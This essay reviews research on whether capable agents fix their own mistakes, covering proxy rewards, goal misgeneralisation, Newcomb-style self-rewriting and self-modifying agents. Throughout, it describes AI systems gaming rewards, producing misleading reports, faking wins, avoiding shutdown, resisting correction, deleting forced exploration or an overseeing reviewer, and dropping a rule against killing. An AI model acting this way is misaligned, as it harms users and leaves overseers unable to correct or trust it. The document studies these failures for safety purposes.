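What helps is to revise the sub-task so that it takes account of what lies beyond each door. If the robot pays 10 points for using the near door and 4 for using the far one, the totals are

$$\text{near: } 3 + 10 = 13, \qquad \text{far: } 5 + 4 = 9,$$

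and it walks to the far door. Dietterich repairs his own maze in this way, with doors worth −2 and −6. But somebody has to know these figures, and they come from solving the rest of the task. He describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves all the sub-tasks, updates the guesses and repeats. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem undivided.

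Dietterich therefore settles for recursive optimality and relies on the programmer to choose sensible sub-tasks. He has good reason to, because a sub-task that ignores its surroundings can be reused. A robot that has learned to leave a room can use that skill wherever it is going next. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), the programmer can also make exceptions by giving particular sub-tasks the facts they need about the wider situation.

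A bad division can waste much more than four steps. In another of Dietterich's examples, the robot can also move back towards the first room, and the sub-task for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish that sub-task is to go back through a door. It then has to leave the first room again, so it goes back and forth forever, completing a sub-task each time it changes rooms. Ending the second sub-task this way seems natural, since the sub-task for the first room also ends when the robot leaves, and Dietterich reports that mistakes of this sort are easy to make.

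A more capable agent should repair these divisions. Its end is to reach the goal in few steps, so taking 13 steps instead of 9 is a loss by its own standard, and it needs only a map of the two rooms to see this. Dietterich's robot can't do so because it can't reassess the sub-tasks its programmer gave it. If the programmer had supplied a separate sub-task for each door, the robot would soon have learned which to use. A general agent should be able to invent the second sub-task itself, although on a long task it may reasonably decide that checking every division would take more effort than it saves.

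### Sub-programs with goals of their own

Research on embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as a general difficulty for any agent made of parts. An agent that builds houses might start a sub-program to design stairs that suit the house. If the sub-program's only goal is stairs, it might fill the house with them. But there is no point in dividing the work if the sub-program has to take on the whole problem of building a house.

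The agent also needs some way to judge the result. If it judges the stairs by an inspection report, a clever sub-program may produce a misleading report because that is easier than building good stairs. Making the sub-program more skilful can therefore make the house worse. This is a stronger result than in the maze, where extra skill at leaving the room made no difference.

An agent may be able to manage this problem when it writes its sub-goals itself, because it knows what they are for and can withdraw them. The problem is harder when the agent finds its sub-programs by search, which means trying many candidates and keeping whichever scores best. A search for a program that makes good pizza could turn up one whose own goal is to knead dough, since kneading led to pizza in every test. The agent still wants pizza, so it has a motive to replace the program. But if the program now decides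 what happens, it will keep kneading, because its own goal gives it no reason to stop.

### A reward for getting halfway

Designers can also turn a means into an end by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this with a model that has only three states:

- In the *common state* the agent earns nothing. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.
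- In the *instrumental state* it earns −1 a step. It can stay there or move on.
- In the *terminal state* it earns a large reward $M$, and on the next step it is back in the common state.

The designer wants the highest possible average reward per step. Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one in each of the others, so its average reward is

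$$\frac{-1 + 100}{100 + 1 + 1} = \frac{99}{102} \approx 0.97.$$

That is the best it can do. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

Suppose that the designer, to encourage progress, gives the agent a proxy reward of 5 in the instrumental state in place of the −1. By the proxy, the agent earns $105/102 \approx 1.03$ a step on the round trip and 5 a step by staying in the instrumental state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore enters the instrumental state and stays there, which is the worst possible outcome by the true reward. The agent can collect the 5 on every step but the 100 only about once in 102 steps, so staying is better by the proxy whenever the reward for the instrumental state is above about 0.99.

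Marklund and colleagues define this kind of mistake in terms of *value*. The value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible, compared with what it earns on average. In the example, the instrumental state is worth about 97 more than the common state. The agent is about to earn 99 in two steps, when two average steps would bring in about 2. They say that a proxy $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if

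$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. For the proxy that pays 5, it is only about 0.06.

Their first theorem is that even slight conflation is enough. Choose any degree above zero, however small. If the proxy conflates at least that much, then for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$, every policy that is best by the proxy earns −1 in truth. The reason is fairly simple. The value of the instrumental state is close to $M$, so the proxy pays roughly $\beta M$ for every step there, minus 1. The round trip pays $M$ about once in $1/\epsilon$ steps, or $\epsilon M$ a step. So staying wins roughly when

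$$\beta > \epsilon + \frac{1}{M}.$$

With the numbers in the example, this means a $\beta$ of about 0.02.

The theorem covers only the three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't visit the states with high reward often and can easily revisit some state that has high value but low reward. They also acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

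Some trained agents have pursued the means as if it were the end. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward learned from people's judgements. To finish the level, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Another program, playing a boat race, earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. A simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving closer to its destination learned to circle round it. Brown University (2024) similarly warns in lecture slides that a football robot rewarded for getting the ball may earn more from touching it than from scoring.

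These failures are easy to spot on a screen, but the same failure might be harder to spot in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Marklund and colleagues also imagine this case, in which patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the therapist's reward comes from professionals' judgements of good sessions, each short success probably brings reward. A cured patient leaves and brings no more, so the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever, and each session would look like competent treatment.

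Conflation could even lead an agent to avoid being shut down. The usual argument for why an agent would do this, which goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom, is that staying switched on is a useful means to most ends. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that the designer wants the agent to shut itself down, and that part of the reward is for steps towards shutdown. The agent then has a reason to keep taking those steps without ever shutting down.

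### Learning the wrong end from people's choices

A designer who knew about this could avoid rewarding means. But designers often have a program learn the reward from people's choices, and people often choose things as means to something else. If Alice orders vegetables instead of ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may hate them and want to be healthy. An assistant meant to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

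In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward that explains their choices. It assumes that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of the clip. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, ending in $s$ and $s'$, then the probability that a person chooses the first is

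$$\sigma\big(V_*(s) - V_*(s')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The program tries to explain the same choices with $\sigma(\hat r(s) - \hat r(s'))$. Given enough data, it can match them only by making the differences in $\hat r$ equal to the differences in $V_*$. The second theorem says just this: as long as the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Conflation is then complete, with $\beta$ equal to 1.

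By the third theorem, an agent that maximises this learned reward in the three-state model always ends up with the worst possible policy, provided that

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is 1/100, this only requires $M$ to be above about 1.01, so almost any prize that makes the journey worthwhile is enough for complete conflation.

The people in this model know the value of every state and choose sensibly, and the program fits their choices perfectly. The failure comes from the program's assumption about why they chose as they did. With longer clips, more of the reward is inside the clip, and the program recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues think that future systems may separate the two better, but they doubt that the separation will be perfect, and in their model even a slightly imperfect separation is enough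 to cause the failure.

### Rewards for progress that do no harm

Designers can still reward progress in some cases. If the only reward lies at the end of a long maze, a learner may wander for a very long time without finding it, so designers add rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when it is safe.

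The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any guess about how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it enters a promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over $T$ steps, everything in between cancels:

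$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same bonus, so, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several known failures of shaping to bonuses that weren't potential-based.

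According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such an agent can earn positive bonuses on individual steps round a circle, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The theorem is about discounted reward, while Marklund and colleagues use average reward. The same cancellation works for averages with $\gamma$ set to 1, because the total bonus stays bounded as the number of steps grows. The table below shows the average reward per step in the three-state example when the designer gives a flat reward of 5 for the instrumental state, gives each state's value as a reward, or uses those same values as potentials. The value of the common state is set to 0.

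| Policy | True reward | Flat 5 | Value as reward | Value as potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 | 97 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same knowledge about means. When the designer uses it as a reward, the agent stays where it is and receives 97 at each step. When the designer uses it as a potential, the agent receives the 97 only once, on arrival, and has to give it back before it can receive it again.

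Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why this works. It proves that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner given no extra rewards but different initial estimates of how good each action is. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent an initial belief about means. If the belief is wrong, experience can correct it, because the agent still has its original end to check it against. A flat reward changes the end itself, so the agent no longer has the original end to check against.

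The guarantee covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. In an example from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent receives shaping rewards based on its straight-line distance from a goal, and falling into lava ends the task. Because the potential has to be zero wherever the task ends, stepping into lava halfway to the goal brings an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward brings only 0.12. The bonuses over the whole task add up to the same total either way, so they wouldn't mislead a perfect learner, but they might mislead an agent that has just begun to learn.

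Designers can also fail to use the safe form. Some now ask language models to write reward functions, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards in its experiments lack the safe form's guarantee. A bonus that the agent can get only once can't accumulate endlessly, but it may still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus on every step is worse, because the agent may get more reward by putting off finishing.

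### Keys and chests

An agent can learn the wrong end even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a maze game in which it earned reward only for opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

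The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They suspect the agent learned to pursue keys because keys came up more often than opened chests, and because collecting keys and opening chests went together in training.

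The key collector scores badly by its own training reward, unlike the agent on the ladder, which scored very well by the reward its designers gave it. One might therefore hope that the key collector is only making an error in means, and that a cleverer version would see that it had enough keys.

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the agent's end is, which we can't tell from its behaviour. It might want to open chests and have an outdated rule of thumb about fetching keys first, or it might want the keys themselves. Chasing the keys in the corner fits the second idea slightly better, because an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have no reason to chase the ones it already had. But a network that misread the picture would do the same. Langosco and colleagues claim only that some plausible goal fits what the agent does.

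The agent may not have a single end. Agents like this one have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good the situation is. In another game, the agent had always found a coin next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then made the wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. Neither part was tracking the coin, and the two were tracking different things. The self-correction argument assumes an agent with a definite end that it can check its sub-goals against, and this agent may have only a collection of habits.

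Later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere and begun to look for ways to fix it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting apples and penalised when monsters caught it. The agent also learned to collect shields. In new conditions it gathered somewhat fewer shields and more apples, but it adjusted less than an agent with more suitable training. So it partly corrected its sub-goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply wanted shields.

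More varied training helps. In the game with the coin, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels. The problem was harder to fix in the keys-and-chests game, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They trained agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were like the test levels.

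They also explain why a small share of levels that tell the two goals apart may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training accepts any policy whose average score is within 0.05 of the best, and only 3% of the levels tell the two goals apart. An agent can score 0 on those levels and still pass, because doing so lowers its average by at most 0.03.

Their remedy is to measure *regret*, which is how far the agent's score on a level falls short of the best possible score. A second program keeps choosing levels where regret is high, so an agent with the wrong goal soon practices often on the levels that expose it. In theory, this always works if both programs do their jobs well. It usually helped in experiments, but one version did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. That version estimated the best possible score on a level from the best score the agent had achieved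 there. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely happened to get a high score, so its estimated regret was small and the second program didn't choose those levels.

KataGo had much the same problem with its rings, because a player that measures itself against its own best play can't tell how much better it could play. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the true best score separately and supplied it, the same method worked even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

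All of this depends on a correct reward for the levels that matter. If the agent were rewarded for collecting keys, searching for high-regret levels would only train it to collect them more thoroughly.

### What a more capable agent would do

However capable it becomes, the agent in the instrumental state has no reason to move on, because it would score about 4 points less per step on the proxy if it left. It may know that its designer wanted it to reach the terminal state, just as the machine with the dopamine drip knows what people meant by happiness. The error is therefore in the agent's ends, though it looks to the designer like an error in means.

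More capability can even cause the failure. Suppose an agent in the instrumental state plans only ten steps ahead. It can collect a proxy reward of 50 by staying or at least 100 by moving on, so it moves on. It keeps cycling as the designer hoped, earning a true reward of 0.97 a step. If it instead plans a hundred steps ahead, it expects a proxy reward of 500 from staying, which is more than it expects from leaving, so it stays and earns a true reward of −1 a step. Planning further ahead lowers the agent's true reward because it makes the agent better at maximizing the proxy.

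This makes tests of rewards for means unreliable. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward by learning from a proxy than from the true reward itself. A designer who tests such a proxy on a weak agent may therefore find that it works well, and have no warning of what a stronger agent will do with it.

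People are capable agents, yet they leave this kind of mismatch alone. Langosco and colleagues observe that evolution selected for having descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, which used to lead to descendants. Many people understand this well, but few conclude that their love of food is a mistake and try to have as many children as they can. Similarly, an agent trained to want keys might study its training, work out exactly why it wants them, and still keep collecting them.

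None of this is a counterexample to the argument for self-correction, which only covers errors by the agent's own standard. But that restriction limits how people can use the argument. To predict that an agent's odd sub-goal will disappear with more intelligence, they need to know that the agent pursues it as a means. For example, greater intelligence should stop an agent from hoarding keys if it wants them to open chests, but will help it find more if it has come to want the keys themselves.

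Only someone who still holds the original end can correct errors of the second sort. The company that sells the AI therapist would presumably notice that patients never get past one minute, and change the reward. Marklund and colleagues expect that the therapist might then settle on some other means, which the company would also have to notice. They would prefer a method that doesn't depend on catching each bad behaviour after it appears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will be better at finding the rare situations that expose a wrong goal, so that designers can correct it during training. The extra capability would then serve the designer's end, but only if it is used to find such situations before the agent can resist correction.

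## Agents that rewrite themselves

People who expect an agent to correct its own mistakes often rely on self-improvement: they expect it to rewrite any faulty methods, as Omohundro thinks advanced systems of any design will want to do. But the agent has to use its existing methods to decide which rewrites are improvements. If its way of making decisions is faulty, it will judge the replacement in that same faulty way. The best-known example starts with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

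### Newcomb's problem

A predictor that is almost always right puts two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what the action would cause. Nothing it does today can change what the predictor did yesterday, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. If $q$ is its probability that the million is there, its options are worth

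$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever $q$ is, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty. If its predictions are 99% accurate, agents that take both boxes average $11,000, and agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, states a general principle behind taking both boxes. The principle is that nobody should choose an option while knowing of a specific alternative that would leave them better off. Someone who takes only the opaque box knows that taking both would have given them another $1,000.

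### A rewrite at seven o'clock

Suppose a CDT agent wants money, will play this game many times this afternoon, and can rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. The predictor predicts by scanning the agent's code. For some of the games it scanned the code at 6 a.m., and for the others it will scan at 8 a.m.

In the games with the later scan, the code that the agent writes at 7 determines what the predictor finds at 8, and so whether it fills the box. This is ordinary causation, which CDT takes into account. A successor that takes one box will average $990,000 in these games, and a successor that takes both will average $11,000. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box.

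The agent can't affect the scan at 6, because it has already happened. As far as the agent is concerned, the probability $q$ that the million is there is the same whatever it writes, so a successor that takes both boxes will again get $1,000 more. So the agent writes a successor that takes both boxes in the games with the earlier scan.

The program the agent judges best takes one box if the prediction depends on the agent's state after the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise. Arbital's *Son of CDT* names this successor after the theory that produced it, causal decision theory.

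Under its two rules, the successor wins very different sums in the same game against the same predictor, depending on whether the predictor scanned the agent before or after 7. A predictor that scans the agent at 6 can work out from the code what the agent will write at 7, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Over 100 games, half of each kind, the successor wins about $50 million on average. An agent that had taken one box from the start would have averaged $99 million.

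Another rewrite at noon wouldn't help, because the scan at 6 is no easier to change at noon than it was at 7. The agent is already intelligent enough to see all this, and can work out the $99 million as easily as anyone else.

Some threats exploit the same gap. Suppose a blackmailer scanned the agent at 6 and threatens only agents it predicts will pay. At 7 the agent can't change that scan, so it considers only what its successor should do if a threat arrives. If paying costs less than the threatened harm, it writes a successor that pays. The blackmailer predicted this, so it sends the threat. It would not have threatened an agent that was always going to refuse.

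### Has the successor kept a fault?

The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use causal decision theory (CDT) would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. This applies the self-correction argument to one method, and it is only partly right, because the agent stops using CDT only in the cases where CDT recommends stopping.

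*On Functional Decision Theory* explains that critics of CDT judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. Agents that take one box end up richer, so the critics conclude that taking one box is rational. They propose functional decision theory instead. Roughly, an agent following this theory asks what its decision procedure should output, given that an accurate predictor's model of the procedure will output the same thing. This agent takes one box no matter when the scan happened. The critics think the successor has inherited a serious fault and will keep it however clever it becomes, because the fault comes from the standard it uses to judge rewrites.

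Causal decision theorists see no fault. When the boxes are on the table, taking both brings in $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor rewards people who are disposed to turn down the extra $1,000. If a billionaire paid people to believe that 51 is prime, you would have a good reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. On this view, the agent rewrites itself at 7 because the new disposition pays, and has no reason to acquire it in cases where the disposition can no longer affect the payment.

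That reply explains the successor's behaviour well, but it leaves CDT with a problem about choices over time. At 7, the agent would pay up to $979,000 a game to stop itself from making a choice in the afternoon that it considers rational. Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle about single acts also supports a similar principle about sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate.

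Both sides agree that the agent's end is money and agree on every sum in the example, but they disagree about whether the agent can still get the million by taking one box once the scan is over. So even a precisely defined end doesn't always settle what counts as an error in means. The first of the four conditions is that the error must be an error by the agent's own end, and here that also depends on how the agent compares actions. If the critics are right, the agent has a fault that loses it money, and it could read about the fault and understand it without ever wanting to repair it.

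### Which rewrites would a perfect agent accept?

Few agents will meet a predictor like Newcomb's, but any agent that can change its own code might damage itself or exchange its end for an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a perfectly rational agent would do this. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses either the policy that will make the next decision or the utility function (the scores for outcomes) that this policy will serve. It can make almost any such change.

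In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that makes its utility function return 1, whatever happens, if it types a certain command instead of a move.

To decide whether to type the command, the agent estimates the value of its future,

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(h_k) \mid \pi\big],$$

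where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to $k$ steps from now, $u$ is a utility function, $\pi$ is the policy making the choices, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After the command, the agent will have a new utility function and a new policy, so it matters which ones the agent puts into this sum. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
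- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on making the choices.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function, and takes into account that the new policy will make the choices.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step when it tries to win and 0.05 when it no longer cares. Suppose also that $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10.

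| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command and loses interest in chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving, so that nobody can change its utility function back. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command or wreck its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to modify itself.

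Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally in the situations it meets. If a new policy would do worse than the present one in some situation that might come up, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, so an optimal agent doesn't install it. The policy at the next step is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

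Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that rewrites itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement, so their agent may make harmless changes that gain nothing. It can also make useful changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves essentially the same way.

They call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well, since these agents optimise their first utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each rewrite would do. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because that changes the agent's evidence and leaves its utility function alone.

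More importantly for self-correction, the agent in this theorem has no faulty methods to repair, because it already chooses perfectly given its beliefs. It only has to avoid getting worse. Its beliefs can still be wrong, and its rewrites may even prevent it from correcting them. For example, if its designers have made it explore, it may rewrite itself to stop, since exploration usually lowers expected utility, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

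The agent from the discussion of faulty priors, which thought its second action would probably end all reward, shows how bad this could be. It valued its safe action at 50 and the second action at 1, so it would expect to lose 49 from a single forced trial. If it could edit its code, it would delete whatever was going to force the trial. It would have learned from that trial that the second action gives twice as much reward as the safe one.

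### Small errors in choosing a successor

An agent that needs to improve itself is imperfect, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even an almost perfect agent can eventually lose everything by rewriting itself.

They use the same model, but with an agent that makes small mistakes when it chooses. An $\epsilon$-optimiser is an agent whose choice is never worth more than $\epsilon$ less than the best one available. Let the agent satisfy this when it starts. Tětek and colleagues prove that, on average, its loss of future value at step $t$ is at most

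$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the value of the best possible future. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when discounted to the start, so the agent may accept it whenever that product is at most $\epsilon$.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible future is worth 100. If the agent's choices are always within 0.1 (a thousandth of that value) of the best, the loss it may have accepted is about 0.27 at step 101, 2 at step 301, 15 at step 501, and the whole 100 from step 689 on.

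Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that does almost as badly as the bound allows. It can take a good action worth 1 or a useless one worth 0. Each version installs the next, and with the numbers above, the first 688 versions take the good action. Version 689 and all later versions take the useless one. Seen from the first step, this plan's value is less than 0.1 below the optimum, so the first version can choose it and still count as an $\epsilon$-optimiser.

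An agent that discounts more heavily can go wrong sooner. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the permitted error is again a thousandth of the best possible value, the agent can have lost everything by step 67.

A rewrite with a good average outcome can also carry a small risk of disaster. With the first set of numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent for good lowers the expected value of a rewrite by less than 0.1, so the agent may accept that rewrite too. If the disaster then happens, its low probability beforehand does not protect the agent.

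These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that no human can correct it. Their limit on the size of each error is also a maximum, and an agent whose errors were mostly much smaller, or fell at random, might last far longer.

The comparison with agents that can't rewrite themselves also needs care, because Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent stays within $\epsilon$ of the best choice in every situation, including step 689. But a fixed plan to act well for 688 steps and then do nothing useful would look as good from the first step as the chain of rewrites does. The trouble seems to come from judging a plan only once, long before its consequences, with no chance to reconsider it. Rewriting makes this possible because it can remove the decision-maker that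 would have reconsidered.

That suggests a partial remedy, which is to have an unmodified copy of the original agent review the plan every 100 steps. If the copy reviewed as accurately as before, the average loss could never grow much beyond 0.27. This works only if the agent leaves the reviewer alone and lets it overrule later versions. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They note that knowing might not help much, because the agent would make the same kind of error when it reasoned about its errors.

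If the agent's end really is discounted reward, accepting such a plan at the start loses it at most $\epsilon$ by its own standard, so it has little reason to look for the mistake. Tětek and colleagues think that designers are more likely to add discounting for convenience, for instance because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case the loss at step 689 matters a great deal to the designers. The original agent is no longer making the decisions by then, but the loss would matter to it too if it were.

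### Errors that don't compound

Tětek and colleagues found a different pattern for agents that always choose perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge of the world, of what people value or of how much the future should count. The worst possible loss for such an agent stays the same however long it runs. The agent never installs a successor that it thinks would do worse, so its rewrites add no harm beyond what its inaccurate knowledge already causes.

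A limit that doesn't grow can still be very high. In one of their constructions, an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step until a disaster happens, and nothing after that. One action is safe, and the other has a 2% chance of disaster. The agent believes that both have a 1% chance, so each estimate is off by one percentage point. Since the actions look equally good to the agent, it may take the dangerous one every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it then loses about two-thirds of the reward it could have had.

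Rewriting itself doesn't help this agent, because any successor with the same beliefs will also think the two actions are equally risky. The agent would need to find out more about the actions, but in this model the error in its beliefs can persist whatever it sees.

### Why would the end stay fixed?

So far the agent has mostly kept its end while changing its methods, as the self-correction argument requires. The usual reason to expect this is that an agent judges a change to its end by the end it has now. Gandhi, who doesn't want to murder anyone, would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he can see that taking it would lead to murders. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that an agent will never choose an action that would change its utility function if it cares only about maximising that function and is intelligent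 enough to predict the change.

An agent may give up its goal, as Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser does in return for a mountain of paperclips, but the tendency to preserve goals seems fairly general. Gallow found a general bias towards preserving desires in agents with randomly drawn desires, though he found no such bias towards cognitive enhancement. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also preserves its goal, because its designers made it judge the future by its present utility function. Their hedonistic agent, which may be just as good at planning, gives up its goal at the first opportunity.

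Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

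In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

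This is a claim about what rationality permits. Southan, discussing the paper with readers in a forum thread titled *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that AI systems would not be making a mistake about means if they dropped their goals, and he doesn't predict that they will.

### Replies to the timing problem

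Several readers answered that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and knows the wall won't be blue unless she presses the button. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she knowingly fails to take that means.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this and call it the delay objection. They accept that an agent would normally be irrational to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, as Marian would be if she threw away her brushes. They make an exception when the means it gives up is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails to achieve it. One critic responds that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means, even if it no longer has the goal by the time it fails.

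The critic seems to be right about this. Taken literally, the exception would cover far more than changes of mind. A mother who wants her children to have enough money after her death will have no goals at all by the time they run out of money. If means-rationality permits people to neglect any goal they won't have at the moment of failure, it never requires her to buy life insurance, however much she wants to provide for them. Most people would say that failing to buy it is an ordinary mistake about means.

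Other readers thought the argument must be about very short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, but the second also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that counts only the next step's paperclips is indifferent between them, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make chooses the first, because wanting cakes would stop it making more.

One of these readers added that an agent usually needs to look only two steps ahead to have a reason to keep its goal, but noticed an exception. Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it plans to get materials now and make the paperclips next. If killing people wouldn't produce more paperclips at the second step, the agent loses nothing within its two-step plan by dropping the condition against killing. It might do so, and start killing people later when that becomes useful.

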